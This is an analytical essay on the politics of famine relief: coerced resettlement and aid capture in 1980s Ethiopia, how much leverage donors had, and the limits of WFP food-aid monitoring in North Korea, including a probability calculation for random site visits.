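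Resettlement also took food from people who stayed behind. Human Rights Watch reports that between June and September 1985 the RRC sent the famine province of Wollo, with three million people, an average of 8,630 tonnes of grain a month, or about 3 kg a head, against an estimated need of 35,000 tonnes. The capital, Addis Ababa, with 1.4 million people, received 12,000 tonnes a month, or nearly 9 kg a head. Over the next four months, as the second phase of resettlement got under way, Wollo's monthly average fell to 1,535 tonnes, or half a kilogram a head. Charities also brought food into Wollo, so these figures understate what people there had to eat, but party officials stopped some of the charities. They ordered the Philadelphia Mission at Kundi, for example, to postpone its distribution until recruitment in the district was over. Cutler, who saw the relief operation in June 1985, also concluded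 that the government directed relief to encourage resettlement.

The transit camps were the clearest form of aid capture, because the government used the food that kept people alive to get them onto the resettlement trucks.

### How strong is the evidence of coercion?

The government insisted that every settler was a volunteer. Cultural Survival's *The Politics of Famine in Ethiopia* reports on interviews with 250 refugees in Sudan in early 1985, including people who had escaped from the settlements. It found no escapee who had gone willingly, and all the escapees said they had lost family members in the move. Those from Tigray had on average grown 80 percent of the cereals they needed in 1984 and had owned more than 22 head of livestock. One man said soldiers took him while he was selling mangoes from his irrigated farm. If these accounts are right, many of the supposed famine victims had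 not been starving.

Someone who risks his life to escape resettlement is more likely than most settlers to have been taken by force. The interviewers acknowledged that they had reached only people for whom resettlement had failed. They had tried to get to the settlements through Addis Ababa but were refused. Their interviews are good evidence of how soldiers took people, but they can't reliably show what proportion of settlers were taken by force.

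MSF's staff were at Korem and knew the camp's usual numbers, so they did not have to rely on refugees for what happened there. UN staff who came two days after the October raid confirmed the size of the earlier population. A Red Cross official separately received reports that militiamen had beaten people while loading them onto the trucks. MSF could not see the rest of the journey because the authorities kept its staff out of the transit camps, but its medical coordinator, Brigitte Vasset, visited two settlements in March 1985. She thought the people there were adequately fed, though she wondered whether this was because the weakest had already died. She also noted that both settlements had opened in late 1984, when departures from Korem still seemed relatively voluntary.

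Alula Pankhurst, whom Human Rights Watch quotes repeatedly, studied a resettlement village for a doctoral thesis completed in 1990. His informants had stayed in the settlement, so his sample is probably biased in the opposite direction from the refugees in Sudan. They talked more about hunger than about armed force. A settler named Yimam said that his family could not last from March to April, and that they would never have left if they had somehow got through that month. Another compared the transit camp to a rat trap.

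Pankhurst's thesis also contains the nearest thing to a national figure. A government survey found that 38 percent of settlers belonged to categories that officials could select whether or not the person wanted to go, such as people behind on their taxes or unemployed in the towns. Some of the other 62 percent agreed to go while officials were withholding their food, so they can't all be counted as free volunteers. Alemneh Dejene, an agricultural researcher in Wollo, recorded that when persuasion failed, party officials used the phrase *bego teseno*, meaning coercion for a person's own good.

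Evidence from the third phase is harder to attribute to a biased sample. Foreign medical staff reported that on 8 February 1988 soldiers at Korem shot 20 people dead and forced 3,000 to leave. The government denied it. Human Rights Watch compared the staff's account with the diary of a man who had visited the area that June and with two other visitors' 1989 interviews with escapees. In several of these accounts, officials invited people to Korem for food or ration cards, and soldiers then surrounded them and loaded them onto trucks. The witnesses disagree about how many people died, and most of them spoke in rebel territory, but so many people are unlikely to have invented the detail about ration cards independently.

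### How many people died?

Nobody counted the deaths while they were happening. Four estimates dominate the argument.

| Source of estimate | Deaths | How it was reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural Survival, July 1985 | 50,000 to 100,000 | Refugee interviews; counts all deaths |
| MSF France, late 1985 | About 100,000 | An aid director's death rate of 15–20%, applied to more than 500,000 people |
| Red Cross field workers, 1985 | About 50,000 | Their estimate that 10% had died |
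| Human Rights Watch, 1991 | At least 50,000 or so | Surveys and registers; counts only deaths beyond those expected |

MSF's figure comes from one man, Jack Finucane, an Irish priest who ran the charity Concern's work in Ethiopia. He told a private meeting on 17 September 1985 that in his opinion 15 to 20 percent of those moved had died on the way or in their first three months. For 500,000 people that is 75,000 to 100,000 deaths, and MSF used the top of the range. A month later, in front of RRC officials, Finucane dismissed Cultural Survival's very similar estimate as unbelievable. The *Sunday Times* then asked Concern's head office in Dublin, which backed MSF's notes of the September meeting and added that in some villages a quarter of the settlers had died. Finucane had good reason to be careful in front of the RRC, because Concern worked in some of the settlements. His dismissal is therefore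 weak evidence against his first figure, but that figure was still an estimate from the villages he had looked into.

Human Rights Watch had better data, starting with a survey by the researcher Asmerom Kidane. He found a death rate of 123 per thousand a year among settlers newly arrived from Tigray and Wollo, which implied a life expectancy of about six years. He had to blame the famine, and political pressure kept the rest of his results from being published. The unpublished results showed a rate of 115 among people already living in the settlements, and similar rates for settlers from districts with and without famine. If famine at home had caused these deaths, settlers from districts without famine should have died at a much lower rate.

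Human Rights Watch estimates that resettlement caused 50,000 excess deaths. A population made up mostly of young adults should lose at most about 17.5 people per thousand in a normal year, but the settlers were losing 100 to 115, roughly six times as many. About half of them came from famine areas, where the death rate was already about 61 per thousand, some three and a half times normal. Counting only the deaths above that rate gives an excess of 14,000 for this half. The other half would otherwise have faced normal death rates, so their excess is higher, at 31,000. Human Rights Watch adds a guess of 5,000 for people who died while escaping. It says the total could more than double with less cautious assumptions.

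Even the lower figure is slightly less certain than the word "minimum" suggests. The RRC's registers for the first year show 110 deaths per thousand in the settlements in Gojjam, but only 34 to 68 in the four other regions listed. The registers leave out everyone who died in a transit camp, on the journey or before registration began, so the true rates were higher by an unknown amount.

The same registers make a death toll of 100,000 hard to support. At the Keto settlement, people died at an annual rate of 122 per thousand in the first three months, so about 3 percent died in that time. For Finucane's 15 to 20 percent to hold at a place like Keto, another 12 to 17 percent would have had to die before anyone registered them. Among those selected from Ambassel in Wollo, 14 percent died in transit camps alone, but Human Rights Watch doubts that this was typical. The evidence supports a toll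 in the tens of thousands. A toll of 100,000 is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

Some people rejected all such figures. Richard Pankhurst, an academic employed by the Ethiopian government, accused Cultural Survival of choosing its data to fit its politics. Kurt Jansson, the UN's emergency coordinator, found this convincing, although Human Rights Watch points out that Pankhurst cited no independent evidence. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) reports that in January 1986 the head of the UN's emergency office for Africa rejected its findings, while the UN's representative in Ethiopia said that statistics were impossible to obtain. If statistics were impossible to obtain, the UN had no firm basis for rejecting MSF's number either.

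### The case for resettlement

Many of the people who defended resettlement knew Ethiopia well, and some had changed their minds. Binet reprints Vallely's report of a tour that the government gave to European diplomats and senior aid officials in January 1985. Cliff Benzel of World Vision, the largest charity in the country, said the early objections no longer applied. These were that the new farms were collective, that the scheme split up families, and that it might not be voluntary. Brother Augustine O'Keefe, who headed the charities' coordinating body, thought donors should get involved and help solve the problems, because anyone who had seen conditions in Wollo and Tigray would realise there was no other option. Even after the October raid on Korem, Jansson urged agencies to support the programme to prevent wider suffering. He said it was not certain that all 600 people had gone against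 their will.

The best argument for resettlement was that the highlands could no longer feed everyone living there. If that was true, relief could only postpone the next famine, and moving some people was a reasonable policy. Proof of coercion does not refute this argument, because a government can carry out a sound policy brutally. Some settlers also received more relief food than they had at home. An old man from the Kelala district told Alemneh Dejene that he had received more in three years at the settlement than in many years at home.

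The evidence on mortality weakens the case for resettlement more, because resettlement was meant to save lives. According to Human Rights Watch's figures, people from famine districts died faster in the settlements than they would have at home, and people from other districts had not needed rescuing. Many of the deaths were avoidable. Officials chose most of the sites within three weeks, without surveying soil or water, and Mengistu picked one of the worst from a helicopter. Highlanders with no resistance to malaria went to lowlands where it was common.

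The programme also failed by its own economic standard. It cost at least $120 million in its first four years, or about $200 per person moved, and the settlements needed relief food every year from 1985 to 1991, even when the settlers' home districts could feed themselves. Settlers cleared large areas of forest, and a government-appointed committee warned in 1988 that within eight years the new areas could be as degraded as the famine zone. None of this shows that the kind of slow, voluntary scheme the RRC's review had recommended would have failed.

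### MSF France and the agencies that kept quiet

In March 1985, long before MSF France spoke out, its board discussed criticising resettlement in public, as Binet documents. Public criticism would have meant withdrawing its teams, and the board chose discreet pressure through the UN instead, as the other charities in Ethiopia were doing. The board still had some hope in late summer, because the transfers had stopped in July and permission for the feeding centre at Kelala seemed possible.

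MSF broke with the government almost by accident. On 22 October its president, Rony Brauman, grew angrier as he described Kelala to English-language journalists in Paris, and told them that MSF would leave Ethiopia rather than be complicit in a criminal policy. He had not consulted his colleagues, and MSF's executive director was furious. Two days later the RRC accused MSF of disinformation and said it would accept the charity's "self-imposed resignation". The raid on Korem followed the next day, and MSF's board then made a deliberate decision to go public. In November Brauman called for a three-month halt to the transfers. The RRC expelled MSF France on 2 December, a week after the charity's staff at Sekota had tried to stop the removal of 100 people and had found 200 more locked in a church.

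Few other agencies supported Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF said that the charities' coordinating body, which had about 40 members, criticised it that December for bringing aid agencies bad publicity. When an Oxfam nurse, Carol Ashwood, said publicly that officials had withheld food to make people resettle, Oxfam replied that it had found private approaches to the government more effective than public denunciation. Officials took Save the Children's trucks twice, and the charity protested only in private. Both charities wanted to protect their relief work, which many people depended on.

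MSF Belgium, a separate organisation, kept quiet because its teams in Tigray had not seen any forced transfers. It had also fallen out with MSF France over Liberté Sans Frontières, a think tank that the French had set up to attack left-wing ideas about poor countries. The Belgians thought the think tank broke the charity's rule of staying out of politics, and suspected that the same politics shaped the French view of Ethiopia. MSF France had sued them over the use of the MSF name and lost in July 1985. In January 1986, six weeks after MSF France's expulsion, MSF Belgium signed an agreement with the Ethiopian government to provide $1 million of medical aid.

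Bob Geldof, who had been at Korem on the Monday before the October raid, sided with MSF's critics. In December 1986 he accused MSF of being a political organisation, six months after Brauman had said in the United States that money raised by Band Aid was being diverted. Brauman's politics are a fair reason to examine his claims carefully. Doing so weakens his figure of 100,000 but not his account of the round-ups, because people with no connection to his think tank saw them too.

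The agencies that relied on private pressure achieved little. In October 1985, a UN food monitor travelling to Kelala with two MSF nurses met about 100 people under guard, and the soldiers said they had orders to shoot anyone who ran. He reported this and four similar incidents, and the UN passed his report to Mengistu. Human Rights Watch describes the official inquiry that followed as a guided tour of transit camps, during which a guide threatened one foreign member with expulsion if he investigated for himself. After the October raid, the authorities did promise not to use charities' vehicles again. But in 1988, when the government instructed agencies to deny the shootings at Korem, a Save the Children representative told a British parliamentary committee only that "we will never know" what had happened.

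### Did publicity stop the transfers?

The government suspended resettlement in early 1986. Human Rights Watch dates the suspension to January, and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) dates the announcement to February. The timing is the main reason to credit MSF's campaign with this. The European Parliament had condemned the deportations the previous December, the American aid agency did the same later that month, and MSF France took its case to North America in January. On 22 March Mengistu announced that all future transfers would be voluntary, apparently in response to his critics.

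Other facts suggest that publicity was not the main cause. Human Rights Watch says it is widely agreed that the government stopped because the programme was expensive and produced little. The transfers had also paused once before, in July 1985, three months before Brauman spoke. Binet links that pause to the rainy season and Vasset to cholera. The government carried on while the publicity was at its height. It raided Korem three days after Brauman's speech and was still rounding people up at Sekota a month later.

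The government also continued to move peasants against their will. While resettlement was suspended, it carried on with villagisation, a separate programme that made farmers leave scattered homes for large planned villages, and thousands of people fled to Somalia to escape it. When resettlement resumed in November 1987, the government broke its promise of March 1986. On 3 January 1988, seven people died at Korem while trying to run away.

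Publicity may still have helped indirectly, by making the programme harder to fund. The UN's representative had urged donors to fund resettlement in October 1985, and each new report of people forced onto trucks made that request harder. But the United States had refused to support the programme from the start, well before MSF spoke, and no known government record explains the decision. At most, the evidence supports the claim that publicity added to a financial problem the government already had.

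## Why did donors gain so little control over aid in Ethiopia?

The United States distrusted the Ethiopian government well before the resettlement trucks began leaving Korem. Because of this distrust, it approved food aid slowly in 1983 and early 1984, which delayed relief and gave it almost no extra control. After television coverage of the famine made delay impossible to defend, it sent food in bulk and tried, mostly without success, to bargain over where the food went.

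### The cost of caution

In December 1982 Catholic Relief Services asked for 838 tonnes of American food, enough to help about 5,000 families in Meqele for nine months. USAID usually took two or three weeks to process such requests, but this one took five months, until 7 May 1983. In November 1983 the charity asked for another 16,000 tonnes, for some 55,000 families in Tigray and Eritrea. It waited six months, until 18 May 1984, and got only half the food it had asked for.

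GAO's *The United States' Response to the Ethiopian Food Crisis* (1985) attributes both delays partly to fear of diversion and to poor relations between the two governments. Much of the fear came from allegations that turned out to be false or minor. The *Sunday Times* story of March 1983 concerned European food, and European officials had already investigated the charge and rejected it, but USAID still wanted the details before going ahead. That November, the American embassy reported that donated vegetable oil was on sale in local markets. Catholic Relief Services checked the contract numbers on the cans and found that none matched its deliveries, but USAID told the charity the following April that the question remained open. A USAID team investigated in May and found petty pilfering and people reselling their own rations, and approval came a week later.

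American officials also wanted to help people in rebel-held areas. They told GAO that they had agreed to approve the Meqele request once they had found a charity to run a feeding programme from Sudan. The aim was reasonable, but hungry families in Meqele had to wait for a decision about aid to people elsewhere.

By early spring 1983 the American government knew that more than three million people in the four northern provinces were badly short of food. Two charities that travelled through Tigray that spring reported acute malnutrition. The magazine Talking Drums (1985) records that UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, also gave a warning that summer. The evidence was more confused by the time of the second request. In January 1984 the WFP announced that the country had enough food, in stock or on the way, to last the year, and in February several large donors refused to commit more without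 proof of need. The Ethiopian government made proof hard to get by withholding harvest and stock figures and restricting travel. It also closed one of its two main ports to food for about five months while asking for more. The second delay is therefore easier to defend than the first, although a USAID team had visited in December 1983 and recommended approving all 16,000 tonnes at once.

The caution achieved very little. Officials had doubted whether Catholic Relief Services could monitor its food in Meqele, but they dropped the objection when the head of the RRC assured the embassy that it could. The WFP did tighten its reporting rules after finding that the RRC had swapped 15,000 tonnes of grain with other state bodies without telling it. But the tighter rules came from an investigation, and getting them did not require holding up food for Meqele.

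GAO relied on interviews for much of this because officials had kept few records, so it is hard to say how much each motive mattered. But slow paperwork was clearly not the only cause of the delays. In July 1983, after 74 members of the House of Representatives had written to complain, Catholic Relief Services asked for 4,500 tonnes to expand the same Meqele programme and got an answer in nine days.

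### Why most aid went to the government side

The government could reach only about 22 percent of the people affected by the famine, but by most estimates over 90 percent of the aid went through its side. According to Human Rights Watch, donors preferred that side because sending aid through it was quicker, cheaper and more public.

Most donors also feared that dealing directly with ERA and REST, the relief bodies linked to the rebels, could endanger programmes the government had already approved, according to *Ethiopian Food Situation* (Barnes 1985), a briefing for the US Congress. The government encouraged this fear by warning agencies, according to Cultural Survival, that it would treat relief from Sudan as an act of war. UN agencies were even more constrained, because they work with member states. The relief consultant Gayle Smith writes that throughout the emergency they had no approval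 to work in guerrilla-held areas.

Donors could avoid some of these problems. MERIP's *Sovereignty and Intervention After the Cold War* (1994) describes the Emergency Relief Desk, which a group of church and other charities formed in 1981 to help move relief from Sudan into Eritrea and Tigray. The Desk acted as an intermediary between donors and the two rebel relief bodies, so a donor government could send food without dealing directly with either one.

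The United States relied mainly on private charities inside government territory, which were due to distribute about 88 percent of its food in the 1985 fiscal year. A charity could watch its own stores, but it worked under the RRC's supervision and needed the government's permission to open a centre. Human Rights Watch's *Starving Tigray, 1984-88* shows that this arrangement had little effect on where food went. Between April and August 1985 the RRC sent Tigray 5.6 percent of its grain, although by its own count 21 percent of the affected people lived there. Eritrea had 14 percent of the people and got 21.5 percent of the grain, so a needy Eritrean received nearly six times as much as a needy Tigrayan. Private agencies distributed food in much the same pattern, except that Eritrea got a smaller share.

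Official statements made the problem harder to see. Peter McPherson, the head of USAID, said that at least 95 percent of emergency relief was reaching famine victims in feeding camps, while relief workers told Barnes that only one victim in seven had access to relief. Both figures could be right, since McPherson's was a share of the food and the relief workers' was a share of the victims.

In August 1985, the UN said that 75 percent of the needy in Tigray, or 1,126,468 people, were receiving food rations of at least 5 kg a month. This claim is hard to defend. Those rations would have taken more than 5,600 tonnes of food, but the RRC distributed 569 tonnes there that month, and World Vision, the main charity working in Tigray under the American programme, was well short of its target of 180,000 people. UN staff had based the claim on a four-day visit to garrison towns with government officials.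 According to MERIP's *Ethiopia and the Politics of Famine Relief* (1987), the UN report helped to defeat a move in Congress for economic sanctions against Ethiopia.

### The threat to supply the north from Sudan

USAID was the only large government donor to consider putting substantial resources into the cross-border operation. The plans it discussed ranged from giving ERA and REST 240 trucks to a program costing over $100 million that included a road from Sudan into central Tigray. USAID hoped to use these plans to threaten that the United States would supply the north through Sudan if the Ethiopian government did not allow more access from its own side. Vice-President George Bush made this threat publicly early in 1985.

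The United States was already sending some food across the Sudanese border. The Christian Science Monitor's *US steps up pressure on Ethiopia*, from February 1985, puts the amount at 11,513 tonnes since the previous October, with 42,713 more to come. But McPherson told the newspaper that he did not think enough food could cross there. He may have been right, but saying so in public weakened the threat.

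Donors were partly responsible for the shortage of trucks. REST ran 55 ageing Fiats for most of 1985. USAID had been reluctant to give Lutheran World Relief, one of the charities supplying the north, another 23,000 tonnes of grain because it thought the charity had too few trucks to carry it. USAID was itself considering whether to provide trucks, and 150 finally arrived in late 1985.

More basically, the threat was weak because other donors, including the UN, were giving to the government side without conditions. The United States gave $350 million in its 1985 fiscal year, and all donors gave a total of $784 million in calendar year 1985. Even if the United States had moved all its aid to Sudan, the government side would have kept more than half of the total.

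No suitable charity would run the larger programme either. USAID asked CARE, one of its main contractors, but CARE refused in March 1985. The work also had to stay secret, because the government would not accept it as legitimate. Secrecy made the programme a poor choice for an administration that wanted American viewers to see it helping. The State Department had also concluded that neither rebel front would make a suitable anti-communist ally.

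Human Rights Watch also cites the fall of Sudan's president, Jaafar Nimeiri, an American ally who was hostile to Mengistu. A popular uprising overthrew him in April, and by the end of the month his successors had sent a delegation to Addis Ababa to discuss ending support for rebels in each other's countries. But USAID had dropped its ambitious plans in early March, so the uprising can't have caused that decision, though it did make the plans much harder to revive.

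The timing also weakens the claim that the Ethiopian army's bombing and fighting led USAID to change course. Human Rights Watch says that the offensive that began in Tigray on 17 February was partly meant to show USAID that REST could not deliver food safely, and that it succeeded. But most of the attacks it records on REST's feeding centres and supply routes came in late March and April, after USAID had changed course. Those attacks did force REST to suspend cross-border deliveries, and threw its work into chaos for a critical month.

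### The refused food truce

Donors also asked the government to let food cross the battle lines. Under a "food truce", both sides would hold their fire while relief went through. The two rebel fronts had endorsed a safe-passage agreement as early as 1983, but the government rejected every such proposal. The acting foreign minister made his remark about "criminals" in reply to an American proposal of this kind in December 1984.

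McPherson then made a smaller request, for "safe passage" for marked food trucks, like that given to Red Cross vehicles. He distinguished this from a truce because the government objected that a truce implied recognising the rebels. Catholic Relief Services, which other charities had criticised for its silence about the north, publicly endorsed the idea. Kurt Jansson of the UN proposed to lead a convoy himself under a Red Cross flag, and Mengistu refused that too. Smith notes that the government did not admit to an armed conflict in Tigray until 1989, and agreeing to let convoys cross the front line would have meant admitting to it.

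The United States had little to offer Ethiopia in return for more control over aid. American law barred development aid to Ethiopia because the government had seized American property without compensation. A congressional source told The Christian Science Monitor that Mengistu would not listen until Washington offered better political relations. The main thing the United States could withdraw was the famine food, and President Reagan had all but ruled that out. *Strong Arming Other Donors* (Laramore, 2019) recounts a meeting in the Oval Office where McPherson showed Reagan photographs of the famine. Reagan replied that "a hungry child knows no politics", and McPherson repeated the line to the press. This helped to get food moving, but it also signaled to Mengistu that the food would probably keep coming whatever he did.

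### When donors acted together

Donors did better when they made a specific demand together. In March 1984 the heads of 15 Western diplomatic missions jointly demanded data the government had been withholding, and got some of it. In late April 1985 the army drove more than 50,000 people out of the relief camp at Ibnat, in Gonder, and burned their huts. The American chargé d'affaires strongly condemned this, other donors and charities protested, and by 9 May the government had agreed to reopen the camp.

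In a 2018 interview, McPherson described another success. European, Canadian and Japanese food was rotting at an Ethiopian port because the government's trucks had not come. The other donors would not join him in a public protest, so he had his deputy secretly photograph the sacks, which had the donors' names on them, and gave the pictures to their ambassadors in Washington. One ambassador asked whether he had kept copies, and he said yes. Within days the donors held a joint press conference. McPherson said Mengistu then delivered "not all that we wanted, but a lot" of trucks.

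McPherson was describing his own success more than thirty years later, so he may have exaggerated some details. His account is still useful evidence of how reluctant the other donors were, since he had to threaten his allies before they would criticise the Ethiopian government. More trucks may not always have meant more relief. Barnes writes that the government had agreed to release 300 trucks to the RRC, but reports in 1985 indicated that it was using them mainly for resettlement. These may not be the trucks McPherson meant.

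Quiet lobbying could work too, but it was slow. In October 1985 the government sent 7,500 tonnes of grain meant for Wollo to Nazareth, in central Ethiopia, supposedly by mistake. Donors needed four months to get the grain to Wollo. None of these successes opened the rebel-held areas to relief from the government side, which was the concession donors wanted most.

### Food for the North

When USAID gave up its larger plans for Sudan, it turned to a programme called Food for the North. World Vision would run it in Tigray and Catholic Relief Services in Eritrea, both on the government side. MERIP reports that Bush negotiated the programme in Geneva with Ethiopia's foreign minister, Goshu Wolde, and that it was meant to bring $27 million of aid to 350,000 people.

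The United States decided to support the programme before it had secured the government's full cooperation. In Human Rights Watch's view, this gave the government the stronger bargaining position from then on. Washington had dropped the alternative, so it had little left to offer in exchange for better terms. World Vision planned three centres in Tigray, but in April the government allowed it only one, at Maichew. Catholic Relief Services gained access to Areza and Barentu.

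The charity left Barentu with the army in July 1985 and came back soon after the army did. The government had been unenthusiastic about the programme until then, but now wanted it to grow. Richard Eney of USAID called this "a complete volte face". One critic said it was hard not to see "an odd kind of coordination" when American food arrived a few days behind Ethiopian troops.

Sheraro, in western Tigray, was a similar case to Barentu. When the army captured the town that April, the government asked World Vision to open a feeding centre there, but the rebels retook the town before the charity could reply. Paul Vallely argued at the time that Western aid workers in newly captured areas would help the army hold its gains, because the rebels would hesitate to counter-attack. But the presence of aid workers did not always deter attacks. In spring 1986 the Tigrayan rebels attacked a military installation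 at Alamata and killed two of World Vision's Ethiopian employees, and the charity's programme in Tigray stopped.

Catholic Relief Services and USAID told critics that hungry people needed food whatever the military effect. The charity also said that some of the 600,000 people it was feeding in Eritrea and Tigray came from rebel areas, though it could not say how many. These are good reasons for feeding people in garrison towns, but weaker reasons for agreeing to the programme before settling where the centres would be. Holding out for better sites might have given the donors more control, but the delays of 1983 and 1984 had already shown that hungry people suffered while officials waited.

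### What else could donors have done?

One position at the time was to feed people by any available route. Cultural Survival's *Famine in Ethiopia* praised agencies that offered food and money to programmes on both sides. Most donors did not do this, and rebel-held areas got less than 8 percent of the food delivered in the year to October 1985.

The American contribution to that share is disputed. The tonnage McPherson's agency had sent or promised by February 1985 would have been worth about $25 million at that year's average price for American emergency food, but MERIP puts American aid to ERA and REST in 1985 at less than $5 million. Either much of the promised grain never arrived or MERIP counted only part of it. By either figure, the United States sent far more aid to the government side. The case for using both routes remains strong, because each reached people the other could not.

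ERA and REST wanted donors to bypass the government and give them aid directly. The access figures support a large shift in their favour, and with more trucks they could have moved more food. But sending all aid through them would have abandoned people in government territory, and the offensives of 1985 showed that the army could close the roads from Sudan for weeks at a time. Depending on donors' promises was also risky. Human Rights Watch reports that in late 1984 the Tigrayan rebels expected generous Western aid in Sudan's refugee camps and helped a mass migration there. About 189,000 people arrived at camps where the UN had planned for 50,000, and an estimated 10,000 to 15,000 of them died.

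The third position was to cut the aid. *Time for Action Against Mengistu's Ethiopia* (1987), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, called for economic sanctions and an end to all American assistance, including humanitarian aid. It argued that the government had earned more from import fees on relief, at $139 a ton, than from coffee. At that rate, fees on all the food that reached the government side in the year to October 1985 would have come to about $136 million, well short of what coffee brought in during 1984. Part of the money also paid for unloading and trucking.

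The United States came closest to testing this policy in 1983 and early 1984, when it was slow to give aid. This did not make the government take the famine more seriously. From May 1984 officials stopped talking about the food shortage and prepared for the revolution's tenth anniversary. It was a poor test, because Washington never said what the government had to do to get more food, and other donors were still giving. By 1987 there was also little American aid left to cut. USAID was asking Congress for $3.4 million for the following year, about one percent of what it had given in 1985. Two members of Congress had a stronger measure in mind, a ban on imports of Ethiopian coffee. A ban would have put much more pressure on the government without stopping any food aid, though some of the harm would have fallen on the peasants who grew the coffee.

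## What could monitors check in North Korea?

In 1999, WFP had about 19 full-time monitors in North Korea, who made more than 300 visits a month. North Korean officials wrote the delivery records, approved each trip in advance and chose which schools and hospitals the monitors saw, so the monitors had little chance of uncovering a fraud like the one a single UN food monitor found in Eritrea in 1985, in which militiamen were each drawing rations under six names.

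Most of what outsiders know about these limits comes from WFP, which described them to GAO for its October 1999 report. GAO's investigators never entered the country. They planned a trip for early August, with support from WFP and the State Department, but the day before they were due to go, North Korea told them not to come. They relied instead on interviews at WFP's headquarters in Rome, a meeting in Washington with its country director, written answers from its Pyongyang office, and reports from the Consortium, a group of American charities that monitored part of the American food aid.

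Tony Hall, an Ohio congressman who had been to North Korea five times, attacked the report at a hearing later that month. According to the transcript, *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea II* (House Committee on International Relations, 1999), he complained that GAO had gone only to Rome to investigate North Korea, and said it should have applied again for visas, as he had often had to. He also mentioned reports that WFP had once turned down one of the investigators for a job. Benjamin Nelson of GAO confirmed that the investigator had applied but said this had no bearing on the report. He also pointed out that North Korean officials would have controlled a GAO visit just as they controlled WFP's. Hall's objections are fair reasons to be careful with GAO's tone, but they matter less for its main findings, because WFP admitted that its own controls fell short even though it had every reason to present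 them in a good light.

### From the port to the school

WFP and the government set up a tracking system in 1997. They first signed a plan for how much food would go to each county warehouse. When a truck left a port or railway siding, North Korean officials filled in a waybill, a form listing its cargo and destination. Each waybill had colour-coded copies in English and Korean. Officials later collected the waybills for each shipment and passed them to WFP, whose staff entered them in a database and compared them with the plan.

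WFP compared a plan the government had helped write with waybills the government had filled in. This would reveal a truck that went to the wrong county only if officials recorded the trip honestly. WFP's monitors could not stop a truck on the road or enter a warehouse unannounced, so they had no independent way to tell whether a waybill was accurate.

The waybills also covered only the middle of the journey. Some food left the port by barge or by train, which could take seven days, and WFP could not track it until workers moved it onto trucks. The waybills ended at the county warehouse, but the food still had to reach an estimated 43,000 schools, hospitals and other institutions. Haggard and Noland thought diversion was most likely on this last stretch.

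| Stage | Who kept the records | What WFP could check |
|---|---|---|
| Train or barge | Outside the waybill system | Nothing until the food reached a truck |
| Truck to county warehouse | North Korean officials | Waybills against the agreed plan |
| County warehouse | The warehouse manager | Papers, during approved visits |
| Warehouse to institution | The manager and the institution | Sometimes, one set of records against the other |
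| Institution to recipient | The institution | Records and stocks on site, but rarely the distribution itself |

WFP believed the warehouse managers provided a further check. They received copies of the plan, and WFP expected them to complain if their food did not arrive. This may well have discouraged theft on the road, since a hungry county would want its full share. But it depended on managers being willing to complain about their own government, and it could not stop the county itself from sending the food elsewhere.

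The agreements with WFP also required the government to submit an audited report after each relief operation, covering how much food had arrived, where it went, how much was lost and whether the recipients were better nourished. By October 1999 WFP had completed four operations in North Korea and had not received an audit for any of them. Late paperwork was common in other countries too, and WFP's own reports to donors were often more than a year late. But without any audits from North Korea, WFP could not give donors a full account of 1997 or any final report on 1998.

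### What happened on a visit

Each week the monitors submitted a plan, and the government decided which counties they could enter. Once in a county, the monitors chose a warehouse and checked its papers against the tracking records. They then asked to see a type of institution, such as a kindergarten or a hospital, and county officials decided which one. The monitors looked at its records, stored food and building.

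This gave officials time to prepare, and let them pick a school whose records were in order. Nelson told the hearing that some visits had seemed staged to make all the numbers add up. USAID officials who joined a review of the programme in 1997 thought the food distributions they watched were staged too. Only some of the people on the lists turned up, and the depots held less food than the officials had expected from the plan.

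Language was another obstacle. The Consortium's 1997 team reported that its government interpreters seemed mainly concerned with protecting their country's image, and "covered up" things they thought the visitors did not need to see. By October 1999 the Consortium had sent in six Korean speakers. Benjamin Gilman, chairman of the House Committee on International Relations, asked Nancy Lindborg of Mercy Corps, a Consortium member, why the UN team had none, and she could not tell him. Lindborg also told the committee that North Korea preferred to limit any monitor to six months, whatever languages they spoke. Monitors therefore often had to leave when they had begun to learn what a normal county looked like.

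Even on these controlled visits, monitors found some evidence of inflated numbers. In March 1999, European Commission officials reported that kindergartens and nurseries appeared to overstate their numbers by 25 to 30 percent. At the lower figure, a kindergarten with 100 children would claim food for 125, so a fifth of its food would be for children who did not exist. Hospitals also seemed to exaggerate their patient numbers, and in 1998 the Consortium suspected the same of projects that gave labourers food for their work.

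This resembles the Ethiopian fraud with the six names, but the European officials did not establish who ate the extra food. It may have gone to other hungry people. Lindborg said the Consortium believed that county officials sometimes stretched the food to feed as many people as they could. That would still be diversion, but much less troubling than giving it to soldiers.

### Why random visits matter

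WFP estimated that its monitors had never visited 90 percent of the institutions that received its food. Gilman found this alarming, but Hall replied that WFP normally spot-checks about 5 percent of sites in other countries, so the 10 percent it had checked in North Korea was twice the usual rate.

Hall was right that the number of unvisited sites was not the main problem. At 300 visits a month, WFP would have needed about twelve years to see all 43,000 institutions once. It told GAO that even with complete access, it would visit a random sample instead.

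A random sample can be small and still be very likely to find diversion. Suppose that a share *p* of all sites divert food, and that monitors visit *n* sites chosen at random. Each visit has a probability of 1 − *p* of landing on an honest site, so the probability that every visit does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of visiting at least one site that diverts food is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

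If 1 percent of sites divert food, 300 random visits have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. WFP made that many visits in a month, although 300 is only 0.7 percent of the 43,000 sites. If 5 percent of sites divert food, 59 random visits give the same chance. If only one site in a thousand diverts food, a month of random visits has a 26 percent chance of including one, and a year has a 97 percent chance.

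The same calculation can reassure donors. If monitors made 300 random visits and found nothing wrong, WFP could say with about 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of sites were diverting food.

If officials choose the sites and know where food is being diverted, they can keep monitors away from those places, and no number of visits will find the diversion. WFP said the authorities had "rarely" let its monitors choose an institution. Suppose that one in twenty of its 300 monthly visits was random and officials steered the rest to sites that weren't diverting food. If 1 percent of all sites were diverting food, the 15 random visits each month would have had only a 14 percent chance of reaching one. WFP accepted that it could not draw conclusions about the whole country from the places it saw. It also could not freely return to a place that had worried its monitors.

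WFP did not have a complete list of the institutions it was feeding, so its monitors could not have drawn a random sample of them even if they had been free to choose which sites to visit. In August 1999, Catherine Bertini, WFP's executive director, asked the North Korean foreign minister for the list and for better access.

The formula also assumes that monitors recognise diversion when they visit a site where it is happening. If they spot it only half the time, the 95 percent falls to 78 percent. Because the government had several days' warning of visits and its interpreter was in the room, monitors may have spotted diversion much less than half the time.

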